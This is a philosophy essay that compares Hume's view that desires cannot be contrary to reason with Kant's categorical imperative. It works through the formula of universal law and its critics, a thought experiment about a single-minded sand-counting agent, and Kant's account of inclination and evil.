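# Kant's categorical requirements of reason and whether rationality can rule out intrinsic desires

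## Hume, Kant and the question of irrational desires

Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do and to act on the answer. Philosophers disagree about how much of a person's motivation is open to rational criticism. Few doubt that reasoning can correct someone who has the facts wrong or chooses ineffective means. The harder case is a person who has the facts right, chooses effective means, and wants something dreadful. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that such a person need not be unreasonable. He wrote that even someone who preferred "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his own finger would not be going against reason.

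Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), seems to defend the opposite view. He held that moral requirements are requirements of reason, and that they bind every rational being whatever that being wants. If he is right, and if morality forbids letting the world be destroyed to spare one's finger a scratch, then someone who does so acts irrationally, however well it fits his preferences. But the two claims conflict less directly than they seem to, because Hume was writing about passions and preferences, and Kant mainly about what people will.

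The dispute now extends to artificial agents, because people who build and study them want to know whether a very capable system would reject a harmful goal simply by reasoning well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it need not, since the thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Kant's claim seems at first to be a reason to doubt the thesis.

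### Hume's argument

Hume used "passion" for what people would now call emotions and desires. He opposed the old view that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that virtue is reason's victory. He argued first that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Some reasoning concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and a merchant adds up an account only because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects, and someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect does not care about the link between them. Hume then argued that only an impulse can hold back another impulse, so reasoning, which produces none of its own, cannot restrain a passion. He thought that when people say reason has restrained a passion, it was really restrained by a calm passion, such as the love of life or kindness to children, which they mistake for reasoning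 because it causes so little emotional disturbance.

These claims are about causation, so they do not yet show that a desire cannot be irrational. A person might have a desire that deserves criticism even though reasoning cannot change it. To rule out irrational desires, Hume needed a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* calls the Representation Argument. It runs roughly as follows.

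1. To be contrary to reason is to be contrary to truth, and only something that represents an object can be contrary to truth, by failing to match what it represents.
2. A passion represents nothing. It is an "original existence", and an angry man's anger no more refers to some further object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.
3. So no passion can be contrary to reason.

Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if it leads someone to choose means that will not work. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it is not. Hume insisted that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the passion.

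Both premises have attracted objections. The second is hard to accept as it stands, because anger is normally anger at someone, and a desire for peace is surely about peace. A modern distinction can repair it. As PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains, philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit", where a belief is supposed to match the world and a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. On this account desires do have objects, but a desire for something that is not so is still not a mistake about how things are, which is most of what Hume needed.

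The first premise faces a more serious objection. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, points out that it allows only for the rationality of beliefs, and he cites Derek Parfit's protest that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Hume could answer that an irrational action is simply one that results from an irrational belief. Hubin replies with the example of a gambler who knows that the outcomes in a series are independent of each other and cares only about winning, yet bets as though earlier outcomes affected later ones. The betting is irrational even though none of the gambler's beliefs is at fault, so something can be contrary to reason without representing anything.

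This does not show that Hume's conclusion is false, and Hubin himself defends something close to it. The gambler's mistake is about means, and the example gives no grounds for criticising what he wants.

Interpreters disagree about how far Hume meant to limit the role of reason. He extended the Representation Argument from passions to volitions and actions, and Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, takes this to entail that even a person who fails to pursue the means to his own ends does nothing contrary to reason. Other interpreters think Hume held that reason governs only the choice of means. Both readings support the claim usually called the "Humean view", that an intrinsic desire cannot be contrary to reason solely because of its object.

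An intrinsic desire, sometimes called a "basic desire", is a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Hubin's example is the ordinary desire for a drink of water. The desire to turn on the tap is not intrinsic, because a person has it only because water comes out. Whether a desire is intrinsic depends on how it now relates to the person's other desires, not on its history. Hubin imagines someone so used to the pleasure of a cool drink that she has come to want to turn on taps whether or not water comes out. Her desire began as a desire for a means and has since become intrinsic. The restriction to intrinsic desires matters because Hume's two loose senses of "unreasonable" apply mainly to desires for means. If a thirsty person learns that no water comes out of the tap, she loses the desire to turn it on but still wants a drink.

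### Two kinds of imperative

Kant and Hume did not mean the same thing by "will". For Hume, in *Of liberty and necessity*, it was only an "internal impression" that a person feels when knowingly starting an action. For Kant it was the capacity to act on principles that one represents to oneself, and he identified it with practical reason. A person who acts in this way acts on a maxim, or policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim as "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". In one of Kant's examples, a person's maxim is to borrow money when short of it, promising to repay it but knowing that he never will, in order to get out of difficulty. Even if Hume's comparison between anger and thirst is right, it does not carry over easily to a maxim, because a maxim has parts and can be consistent or inconsistent with other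 things the same person wills.

A rational requirement is a standard whose violation makes an agent irrational to some degree. Not every failure is irrational. In Finlay's example, someone who tries to do the right thing but falls over because his shoelaces are tied together is perhaps clumsy, but not irrational. Kant expressed rational requirements as imperatives, sentences containing "ought", because human beings do not always do what they can see to be good. A being with a perfectly good will would always do it, so it would not need the word "ought".

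A hypothetical imperative applies to an agent because the agent has willed some end. For example, a poisoner who has set out to kill a man ought to use a dose large enough to kill him. Kant remarked that the precepts a physician needs to cure a man and those a poisoner needs to kill him are of equal worth insofar as each set achieves its purpose; whether the purpose is good is a separate matter. He also noted that anyone can escape such a precept by giving up the aim, so if the poisoner decides against the murder, the imperative about the dose no longer applies to him.

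A categorical imperative applies to agents simply because they are rational, whatever their ends or desires. Kant's example is the imperative not to make a deceiving promise, which still applies to people who stop caring about money or reputation. The wording of a command does not show whether it is categorical. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" might be advice about keeping one's credit, in which case it would be hypothetical, because it would depend on that unstated end. Kant conceded that observation cannot settle the question either, because a person who seems to keep promises out of duty alone may always be secretly motivated by a fear of disgrace.

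For Kant, an imperative can apply to everybody and still be hypothetical. He believed that all human beings seek their own happiness by natural necessity, so nobody can escape prudential advice by giving up that end. He still classed such advice as hypothetical because it recommends actions only as means. He also thought it too uncertain to count as a command, since nobody can say definitely what would make them happy. A person who wishes for a long life, for example, may get a long life of misery.

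Kant also used "the categorical imperative" to name the supreme principle of morality, which tells an agent to act only on maxims that the agent could also will as universal law. At this stage of the *Groundwork*, he claimed to have shown only what such an imperative would have to contain if there is one. He waited until the book's last section to ask whether anything actually binds people in this way.

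### Why willing an end is more than desiring it

The principle behind hypothetical imperatives is that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, insofar as reason has decisive influence on what he does. Kant thought this was true because of what willing is. To will a result is to think of oneself as bringing it about, which already involves thinking of oneself as taking the necessary steps. Someone who claims to will a result but refuses every step that could produce it is therefore inconsistent.

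A person can desire something without being rationally required to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go shopping just now. She does desire a mango, but she is not irrational to stay at home. On the encyclopedia's reading, "if you want pastrami, try the corner deli" is therefore not strictly a hypothetical imperative in Kant's sense, although it has the right grammar, because people can want pastrami without having decided to get any.

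Finlay illustrates the point with two less comfortable examples. In the first, a man whose end is to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary discovers that he can get one only by stealing it. Reason surely does not require the theft. On the formulation Finlay credits to some of his rationalist opponents, it requires the man either to take the means or to give up the end, and he can give up the end by changing his mind. In the second, someone values world peace but believes that only the slaughter of half the world's population could bring it about. She despairs of peace, but it would be absurd to demand that she also stop wanting it on pain of irrationality. Perhaps she could not stop, since people generally cannot drop a desire by deciding to, as they can an end.

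Kant defines ends and inclinations differently. *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* defines an end as an object of choice, the idea of which determines someone to act so as to produce it. Other people can force me to do things that serve their ends, Kant argued, but nobody can force me to have an end, because I have one only by making something my end. An inclination, by contrast, is a habitual desire that nobody chooses, and it arises from a person's sensuous nature, the side of us that feels pleasure and need. *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* makes a related distinction: a person who chooses something, rather than merely wishing for it, is conscious of being able to produce it by acting. Kant added there that sensuous impulses affect human choice but do not determine it. A person who feels an inclination must therefore still choose whether to adopt its object as an end.

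The term "inclination" classifies desires by their origin, while "intrinsic desire" classifies them by whether they serve some further desire. The desires that matter most in the dispute between Hume and Kant tend to be both inclinations and intrinsic desires.

### Three questions about one desire

Anna, a violinist, wants her colleague Paul to suffer after he wins the post she hoped for. She wants this for its own sake and does not think it would get her the post. Hume described having this kind of desire himself. He wrote that an injury often made him desire the other person's "evil and punishment", apart from any pleasure or advantage to himself.

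It could be irrational for Anna to act on the desire, to adopt Paul's suffering as an end, or to have the desire at all. These are separate questions whose answers can differ, but writers on both sides shift from one to another.

Suppose Anna wants to make Paul miserable and could do so by leaking a story, but the leak would also get her dismissed, and she cares more about her job than about his misery. A Humean who accepts standards for choosing means will say that leaking the story would be irrational, but will not say the same of her desire to make him miserable.

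Suppose instead that the orchestra holds an inquiry and asks Anna whether Paul falsified his expenses. He did, and she says so, knowing that it will ruin him. She has a duty to tell the truth, so nobody can fault her answer. But if she gives it in order to ruin him, her case resembles that of Kant's merchant, who charges every customer a fair price because it is good for business. Both acts conform to duty, but this does not show that the maxims behind them are good. Anna's is worse than the merchant's, because its end is Paul's suffering, and Kant counted the happiness of others among the ends that everyone has a duty to adopt. She could also have this end without ever acting on it, if she resolved to harm Paul at the first safe opportunity and no opportunity came. Kant would regard that resolution as contrary to reason, while Hume would recognise no standard that it breaks.

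Suppose finally that Anna notices the desire, dislikes it, and refuses to act on it. She treats Paul fairly and makes no plans against him, but the desire persists. Hume would not call her irrational, and it is far from obvious that Kant would. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant locates practical irrationality mainly in what people will, and Anna's will is not at fault. Kant also wrote that love as an inclination "cannot be commanded", although beneficence can, and presumably the absence of malice cannot be commanded either. Still, it may be possible to fault a state of mind that nobody could be commanded to change. People call some fears irrational without supposing that the sufferer can simply stop having them.

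Two other complaints about Anna's desire are easy to confuse with the charge that it is irrational in itself. The first is that the desire is bad for her. If it keeps her awake and spoils her playing, she has reason to get rid of it. But she would have the same reason to get rid of an innocent craving for late-night television (Hubin's example), so this complaint has nothing to do with malice. The second is that the desire grew out of a false belief, such as that Paul bribed the panel. Hume expected passions to give way as soon as we see the mistake. That is optimistic about resentment, and if Anna still wants Paul to suffer after she learns that he won fairly, we can no longer blame a false belief for her desire.

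Hume and Kant therefore disagree about what Anna may do and what ends she may adopt, but they might not disagree about whether she may want Paul to suffer. An argument that it is irrational to pursue his suffering would not show that it is irrational to want it. That would take a further premise, such as that a fully rational person desires only what she could rationally pursue, and the example of the woman who despairs of world peace is a reason to be wary of that premise.

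## How the categorical imperative tests a plan of action

Kant argued that we can work out what a categorical imperative requires from its concept alone, whereas for a hypothetical imperative we first need to know the end. He reasoned that once we leave out everything an agent might want to achieve, all that remains is the idea of a law that holds for everyone and the requirement that the agent's maxim conform to it. He concluded that there is only one categorical imperative: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. Commentators call this the formula of universal law.

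Kant had reached the formula earlier in the *Groundwork* by asking what principle moves a person who acts from duty. Since such a person does not act for the sake of any hoped-for result, Kant thought that only "universal lawfulness" is left to serve as the will's principle.

Many commentators see a gap in the final step that both arguments share. According to *About the Groundwork*, an online guide to the book, the philosopher Bruce Aune objected that conforming to universally valid laws is not the same as acting on maxims that one could will as universal laws. W. D. Ross, for example, agreed that actions ought to conform to universally valid principles but did not accept Kant's formula, and his position does not seem contradictory. Similarly, a borrower might believe that everyone ought always to do what best serves their own interests. This principle applies to everyone equally, and a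 lie that gets him a loan may conform to it. Yet he could not will that everyone in need of money should lie, because lenders would then stop believing him.

Parfit (2006), in *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law*, traces the gap to Kant's mistaken assumption that a principle which applies to people whatever they desire must be purely formal, constraining the structure of maxims without recommending any end. The principle that everyone ought to relieve suffering could apply to people whatever they desired, yet it recommends an end.

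Not everyone accepts that there is a gap. In *The Derivation without the Gap*, Gaut and Kerstein (2011) reject what they call the received view of the argument. But Greenberg (2011) notes in *On a Presumed Omission in Kant's Derivation of the Categorical Imperative* that Stephen Engstrom, in a later book, repeats Aune's charge that Kant left out at least one substantive premise.

In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) offers one candidate for the missing premise. She takes a maxim to state what the agent regards as a sufficient reason for acting, and compares a sufficient reason to a sufficient cause. If one event is a sufficient cause of another, the connection must hold universally. Similarly, if needing money is a sufficient reason to lie, the lie should still get the money when everyone who needs money lies.

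I doubt that this would move the self-interested borrower. He can agree that everyone in his position has as good a reason to lie as he does, and hope that few of them act on it. Many ordinary reasons also seem to depend on other people not acting on them. For example, a driver has a good reason to take a quiet back road, although it would not be quiet if everyone took it.

### The four steps

Kant restated the formula in order to apply it: act as if your maxim were to become, through your will, a universal law of nature. Onora O'Neill and John Rawls read this as a procedure for making decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows their outline.

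1. State the maxim, including the act, the circumstances and the end.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts in that way by natural necessity.
3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law.
4. If it is, ask whether you could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

A maxim that fails at step three involves a "contradiction in conception", and there is a perfect duty not to act on it, with no exceptions for the sake of inclination. A maxim that fails only at step four involves a "contradiction in the will" and results in an imperfect duty, which requires a person to adopt a certain policy and act on it sometimes and to some extent. If a maxim passes every step, acting on it is permissible.

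In step two, we imagine the maxim of Kant's borrower as a law of nature, so that everyone short of money makes lying promises to repay. People in that world remember what happened to earlier lenders, and Kant says they would laugh at the promise as a vain pretence. The borrower cannot reply that the first few liars would still get their loans, because he has to imagine that the law has always held. At step three, then, he is trying to carry out his plan in a world where lenders do not believe promises, although the plan works only if they do.

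The contradiction arises only when the borrower tries to will his maxim and the universal law together. The maxim of lying for money is coherent by itself. The test also does not depend on a prediction that his lie will encourage others or damage his credit. Kant treated that as a question of prudence, and he admitted that a lie can sometimes be very advantageous.

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had failed to find any contradiction and had shown only that universal lying would have consequences nobody would choose. But the borrower wants this loan, and in the world he has to imagine, he could not get it by promising. That is a difficulty for him even if he does not care whether promising survives in general.

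Korsgaard distinguishes three accounts of the contradiction. On the logical account, the borrower imagines himself making a promise in a world where promising does not exist. On the teleological account, his law would defeat a natural purpose of promising, such as creating trust. The trouble with this account is that he may not share that purpose. Korsgaard defends a practical account, on which the borrower wills an end while willing a world in which his means to it would not work. This is close to the inconsistency of someone who wills an end but refuses the means, so it relies on a standard Kant already needed to explain hypothetical imperatives.

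### Whether the test is empty

G. W. F. Hegel objected that consistency alone cannot produce any duties. O'Neill, in *Acting on Principle*, quotes his remark that "where there is nothing, there can be no contradiction either". One of his targets was Kant's example of a man who considers not returning a deposit. Kant argued that if everyone did this, there would soon be no deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits is consistent and conflicts only with the assumption that there should be deposits, which Kant had not defended.

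Korsgaard answers that Kant does not need this assumption. The man himself wants there to be deposits, because he plans to use the system to get what he wants. He cannot consistently will to use it while willing a law under which it would not exist.

F. H. Bradley argued that the test is too strong. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the test seems to rule out the maxim of helping them. Korsgaard replies that the helper's purpose is to relieve poverty, which is better achieved in a world without poverty. O'Neill notes that critics have often accused Kant's ethics both of prescribing nothing definite and of prescribing too rigidly. These charges are incompatible, since a principle that prescribes nothing definite cannot be rigid.

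Still, Korsgaard's answer to Hegel works only because the man needs the practice he abuses. Someone might instead make false promises to destroy people's trust in promises. If everyone did the same, that trust would disappear, and he would have what he wanted. On the practical account his maxim seems to pass, for the same reason that the maxim of helping the poor passes. So the test does rule out some maxims, but which ones it rules out depends a good deal on the agent's purpose.

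Violence raises a similar problem. Too many false promises would put an end to promising, but no amount of killing would make killing impossible. Korsgaard considers the maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, to get enough sleep. A world where everyone does this involves no logical contradiction.

The practical account rules out some violent maxims. Someone who murders a rival to get a job wants to keep the job, and he could not keep it for long if everyone who wanted it were disposed to murder him. More generally, Korsgaard argues, to want something is to want to be secure in having it. But she concedes that this argument does not rule out killing from revenge or hatred, where the killer wants only the immediate result. Anna, the violinist who wants her colleague Paul to suffer, would present the same difficulty if her maxim were to hurt successful rivals in order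 to see them suffer. A universal law of hurting rivals might endanger her the next time she won a post, but it would not prevent Paul's suffering. The formula of universal law is therefore better at ruling out cheating than at ruling out simple malice.

### How to describe the plan

Any action has many true descriptions, and whether a maxim passes can depend on which ones it includes. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that Kant's test is useless unless we know which descriptions are relevant. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, recalls Anscombe's example of a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the inhabitants of a villa, and killing a group of war criminals. These true descriptions differ in moral significance.

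A dishonest borrower might try to pass the test by adding details to his maxim, such as making lying promises only on Tuesdays in August to lenders with red front doors. A law that covered so few cases would hardly threaten lending in general, but if it were a law of nature, lenders with red doors would know about it and turn him away on those days. The details also misstate his maxim. He would have lied on a Wednesday to a lender with a green door if that had been easier, so neither the day nor the door is part of his reason. Korsgaard holds that a maxim must include the agent's reason, because the point of the test is to find out whether that reason is sufficient.

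Considering the agent's reason also helps with innocent plans that appear to fail the test. The driver could not avoid traffic by taking the back road if everyone took it for that purpose. But he would use another road if that one filled up, so his maxim is really to take whichever road is quieter. If everyone did that, traffic would spread out, and he could still act as he intended.

Anscombe's objection is harder to answer when someone sincerely overlooks a description that matters. The man at the pump might think of himself only as killing war criminals and never consider who else drinks the water. Barbara Herman, a leading Kantian, suggests that people need "rules of moral salience" before they can use the test. These rules, which people typically acquire in childhood, make them attentive to the morally significant features of a situation.

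O'Neill is not satisfied with this, because we would still need to know whether the rules pick out the right features. If they do, it is unclear how much is left for the categorical imperative to do. But she points out that the problem affects almost every approach to ethics, including the Aristotelian approach that Anscombe preferred. She also finds in Kant an account of the kind of judgement required. In "determining" judgement, we already have a concept and ask whether it applies, as when someone checks whether a bird is a chaffinch. In "reflecting" judgement, we have only the particular case and must look for a concept that fits. This describes the skill that the man at the pump lacks, but gives him no rule for exercising it. The four steps cannot replace that skill, since he has to use it before he can state his maxim.

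### Refusing to help

Kant's example of a contradiction in the will is a prosperous man who sees others struggling and thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He will not rob them or even envy them, but he will not help them either. We can easily imagine everyone living by this maxim, so it passes step three. Kant even thought such a world might be better than one where people talk about sympathy while cheating one another.

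Kant argues that the man's plan fails at step four because he may one day need other people's love and sympathy, and his own law would leave him no hope of help.

1. The man wills his own happiness, as Kant thought all human beings do by natural necessity.
2. Whoever rationally wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it.
3. Other people's help will sometimes be an indispensable means to his happiness.
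4. So, if he is rational, he wills that help be available when he needs it.
5. A universal law of indifference would make it unavailable, so he cannot consistently will that law.

The indifferent man's law conflicts with something he already wills, although his maxim does not mention it. According to *About the Groundwork*, this law would frustrate an end that he has necessarily, whereas the borrower's law would frustrate a contingent end, getting the money.

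One objection is that this reasoning would rule out too much. A law requiring people to help one another would also sometimes conflict with the man's will, because he would have to help when he badly wanted to do something else. A Kantian can reply by distinguishing basic needs from other desires. Without help the man might lose his life or his ability to pursue anything, and this matters more to him than the inconvenience of helping.

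Henry Sidgwick imagined a man for whom this reply would not be enough. He is strong and independent, and after weighing the chances he concludes that he would gain more from general indifference than from general benevolence. He knows that he might need help and find none, but he accepts the risk, much as someone might rationally decide not to buy insurance. Kant acknowledged such people in a footnote criticising the Golden Rule, where he wrote that many would gladly agree that others should not help them if this excused them from helping others.

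Some Kantians would have the man choose as though he did not know how strong he was or what place he would occupy in the imagined world, so that he could not count on being one of the lucky ones. But he knows he is strong, and it is not obvious why rationality should require him to ignore that. The requirement looks more like one of fairness. Korsgaard warns that an account of the test must not rely on a conception of rational willing that already has moral content, because Kant ultimately aimed to show that morality follows from rationality.

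### An agent that only counts sand

Suppose a rational agent's only aim is to count the grains of sand on a beach. It never tires, nothing can injure it, and it needs nobody's help. It does not want to be happy, and it wants other things only as a means to finishing the count.

The sand-counter's maxim of counting sand to know how many grains there are passes the test. A world in which everyone counts sand is conceivable. Human beings could not rationally will to live in it if the counting left them no time to grow food, but the sand-counter does not eat, and other people's counting would not frustrate its aim. Kant did claim that a rational being necessarily wills to develop all its abilities, since they are useful for all sorts of possible ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing even for human beings. It offers a repaired argument that begins from each person's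 desire for happiness, so the argument does not apply to the sand-counter.

The sand-counter's plan can fail the test if it involves lying. Suppose a warden will admit the sand-counter to the beach only if it promises to leave at dusk, and it makes the promise while intending to stay all night. If everyone who wanted to stay on a beach made such promises, wardens would not believe them, and the sand-counter would not get in. Its maxim fails for the same reason as the borrower's, however odd its aim. But this result depends on the sand-counter needing the warden's trust. If it could walk past him, it would have no reason to lie. If it could get in by killing him, Korsgaard's point about security would not obviously apply, because an agent that nothing can injure has little to fear from a law that permits killing.

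Suppose a swimmer is drowning near the beach. The sand-counter could save her, but it would lose its place and have to start again. Its maxim is to ignore people in need so that it can go on counting. Kant's argument against the indifferent man does not apply here, because the sand-counter does not will its own happiness. Even if its happiness consists in counting, it does not need anyone else's help to count.

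A Kantian might object that no finite agent could be that self-sufficient. If a cliff might fall and bury the sand-counter, it has a reason to want others to be willing to dig it out, and the argument for a duty to help applies again. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that such agents exist, but it makes the duty depend on vulnerability as well as rationality. Kant insisted that moral laws hold for all rational beings and warned against deriving them from the particular nature of human beings. In a note to his translation of the *Groundwork*, Allen Wood says that the argument for beneficence is possible only because we can ascribe to all rational beings the pursuit of their own happiness, and with it a wish for other people's help. The sand-counter does not pursue its own happiness or wish for help.

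Korsgaard suggests another way to support the argument. Some purposes may belong to the will as such, for example being effective in pursuing its ends and being free to adopt new ones. The sand-counter might then need help with ends it does not yet have. She offers this only as a sketch, and it is hard to see why an agent that cares only about counting should value the freedom to pursue something else. If reason requires it to value that freedom, then reason requires an end as well as consistency.

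### Persons as ends in themselves

Kant's second version of the categorical imperative, the formula of humanity, requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. This requirement does not depend on what the agent needs. By "humanity" Kant meant the rational capacity to set and pursue ends, so the formula would protect any rational being, whatever its species.

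People may still use one another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passenger may use a taxi driver to get somewhere if the passenger behaves in a way the driver could rationally consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. But the lender cannot consent to the borrower's plan, because it works only if he does not know about it, and the same is true of the warden.

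The formula of humanity also covers violence that the formula of universal law handled badly. If the sand-counter kills the warden because he is in its way, it may not be using him as a means to anything, since it would be just as pleased if he were not there. But it is certainly not treating him as an end. The same applies to anyone who kills out of hatred, and Korsgaard says the formula deals with such cases without difficulty. Kant came to rely on it heavily. Wood points out in his notes that in *The Metaphysics of Morals* Kant derived only the duty of beneficence from anything like the formula of universal law, and that the other fifteen ethical duties he listed there depend on the formula of humanity.

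The part of the formula that matters for the drowning swimmer is the requirement to treat people as ends. Kant granted that humanity could survive if people merely left each other alone, but he thought this would be only a "negative" agreement with humanity as an end in itself. If another person is an end in herself, her ends must also be mine, as far as possible. The sand-counter therefore has a duty to help others even though it will never need help. It may keep counting, but not as its only aim.

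The formula therefore supplies the duty that the earlier argument could not, but it relies on a much larger premise, that rational nature exists as an end in itself. Kant supports this premise by arguing that a human being necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being does so on the same rational ground, so he concludes that the principle holds for all of them.

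The sand-counter might reject this at the outset. It could value its own existence only as a means of getting the sand counted. If a better counter came along, it might willingly let itself be dismantled for parts. To show that this would be a mistake in reasoning, Kant would have to show that any rational agent must regard itself as an end, whatever it cares about. When he introduces the formula, he calls the claim about other rational beings a postulate and promises to give the grounds for it in the last section of the book.

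## Desires, ends and choices in Kant's account of reason

The categorical imperative tests maxims, the policies people act on. People have a maxim only if they adopt it, which is not how they come to have a craving or a grudge. So to tell whether Kant thought a desire could be contrary to reason, we first need to know how he connected desires with maxims.

### How an inclination gets into a maxim

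For Kant, an incentive is anything that can motivate a person, whether an inclination or respect for the moral law. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), he held that an incentive can lead a free person to act only if she has incorporated it into her maxim, making it a general rule for her conduct. The philosopher Henry Allison named this claim the incorporation thesis. On his reading, which Viljanen (2019) quotes, an inclination becomes a reason for acting only when the agent takes it as a sufficient reason in light of some rule or principle.

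Suppose a man who has given up smoking craves a cigarette after dinner. On Kant's account, however strong the craving is, he smokes only if he accepts it as a good enough reason. The craving does not make him smoke simply by outweighing his concern for his health. In accepting it as a reason, he adopts a policy, such as having a cigarette whenever the craving gets bad. He chooses this policy, though not the craving, and we can ask whether the policy is reasonable.

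Kant thought that responsibility depended on this. If the craving could produce the smoking by itself, natural causes would determine what the man did, and nobody could hold him to account for it. This will not persuade readers who think that natural causes determine what people do and that we can blame people anyway. The thesis also leaves unexplained why the man adopted this policy and not a better one. We cannot cite a natural impulse, because then his choice would not be free. We could cite a further maxim, but he must have had some ground for adopting that one too, and so on without end. Kant concluded that the ultimate ground of such choices is inscrutable.

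People also act on impulse, without seeming to adopt any policy. Kant called sudden feelings that overwhelm a person "affects", and in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798) he gave the example of a rich man whose servant breaks a rare crystal goblet. The man feels as if he had lost all his happiness, although he would think nothing of the accident if he compared it with everything else he enjoys. The Kant scholar Patrick Frierson holds that a person in this state acts without a maxim, as when an angry man simply strikes out.

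Favaretto (2025), in *Kant on the Obstacles of Reflection*, disagrees with Frierson, who relies on Kant's remark that a person gripped by an affect fails to compare it with his other feelings. But Kant wrote that passions prevent a similar comparison, and that a passion presupposes a maxim. So failing to make the comparison is not enough to show that someone has no maxim. This is a good reply, although it does not prove that the angry man has a maxim. If he has none, the categorical imperative has nothing to test in his outburst, and any fault must lie earlier, perhaps in letting his temper grow.

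Kant introduced the incorporation thesis while arguing that nobody can be morally neutral, so he may have had in mind a person's basic moral disposition more than each separate act. On either reading, he was assessing what people do with their incentives.

### Whether inclinations are bad in themselves

Some of Kant's remarks suggest that he disapproved of inclinations. In the *Groundwork*, he wrote that inclinations, as sources of need, have so little absolute worth that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of them. In the preface to *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), he spoke of the strength people need to overcome their "vice-breeding inclinations".

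In the *Religion*, Kant wrote that natural inclinations, "considered in themselves, are good". He thought that trying to root them out would be futile, harmful and blameworthy. A prudent person instead tames them so that they stop clashing and fit together into the whole that Kant calls happiness. He complained that the Stoics fought undisciplined inclinations, which are open to view, when the real enemy of virtue was hidden in the principles people choose.

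One explanation is that Kant changed his mind between 1785 and 1793. Borges (2002), in *Kant on Sympathy and Moral Motives*, asks whether Kant's view of sympathy changed over roughly this period. She argues that respect for the moral law is the only moral incentive in the *Groundwork*'s example of a philanthropist. But even if sympathy is not a moral incentive, that does not mean there is anything wrong with it.

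Kant's remarks in the *Groundwork* and the *Religion* are easier to reconcile than they look. In the *Groundwork* passage, he was ruling out candidates for something with absolute worth on which to base the formula of humanity. An inclination can lack absolute worth without being a fault. Similarly, someone might wish never to need sleep, and might expect any sensible person to share the wish, but it is not a mistake to be tired. In the *Religion*, Kant immediately explained that by "good" he meant only "not a matter of reproach".

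It is still odd for every rational being to wish for something it would be blameworthy to bring about. Perhaps the wish is to be a being without needs, while Kant's warning is for human beings, who have needs and would come to harm if they lost the inclinations that serve them.

The passage in the *Religion* is about natural inclinations, and it is not clear that malice is one of them. Kant's list of natural predispositions includes the drives to stay alive, to have and care for children, and to live in company, as well as a tendency to judge our own happiness by comparing ourselves with others. He called all of these predispositions to good, but said that vices such as gluttony and drunkenness can be "grafted" onto them. Spite is another such vice, grafted onto an originally harmless wish to be nobody's inferior. Kant insisted that nature is not the root of these vices. We therefore cannot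 infer that he thought it good in itself for Anna, the violinist, to want Paul to suffer. His weaker claim, that we are not responsible for the existence of inclinations we did not create, may still apply to her desire.

### Evil as a reversal of order

Kant rejected two simple explanations of moral evil. The first was our sensuous nature, which he thought insufficient because a being with no other incentives would be merely an animal. The second was a malignant reason, which takes opposition to the moral law as an incentive. A being with such a reason would be a devil, whereas Kant thought that even the most wicked human beings recognise the law's authority.

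On Kant's account, everyone has two kinds of incentive, respect for the moral law and self-love, and everyone takes both into their maxims. Good people differ from evil ones in which incentive they make the condition of the other. A good person pursues her own happiness only so long as the law permits it. An evil person, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains, can still accept the requirements of morality, but only as far as his inclinations allow. Kant saw nothing wrong with self-love as such. He asked who would not want things to go well for himself, and he thought self-love became the source of evil only when someone made it an unconditional principle.

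The difference may not show in people's behaviour. Suppose Clara and Martin never lie, Clara because lying is wrong and Martin because liars have to worry about keeping their stories consistent. They may have the same inclinations, equally strong, but Kant would call only Clara good. Martin could not become good by improving his habits one at a time. Kant thought that a drinker who becomes temperate for the sake of his health has changed his practices but not his heart.

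This is a severe standard, since anyone who would break the moral law if offered enough fails it, and Kant believed that even the best people put self-love first. But he distinguished three degrees of evil: a frail person adopts the law but gives in when the time comes to follow it, an impure person needs other incentives to help her do her duty, and a wicked person puts other incentives first. Frailty is hard to reconcile with the incorporation thesis, because Kant described the frail person's good maxim as weaker than inclination at the moment of action, which again makes motives sound like weights on a scale. To keep the thesis, he would have to say that the frail person makes an exception for herself at that moment, and so adopts a policy that conflicts with her official one.

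Self-love as Kant understood it includes comparing ourselves with others, so it can explain some malice. Kant cited travellers' reports of massacres from which nobody had benefited, and suggested that the victors enjoyed their own superiority and the destruction they could cause. Anna likewise gains nothing if Paul suffers, and she might give up something she values to see it. Self-love still covers her case if Paul's success makes her feel small. If she wanted him to suffer without any such feeling, "self-love" would mean little more than doing what one is inclined to do.

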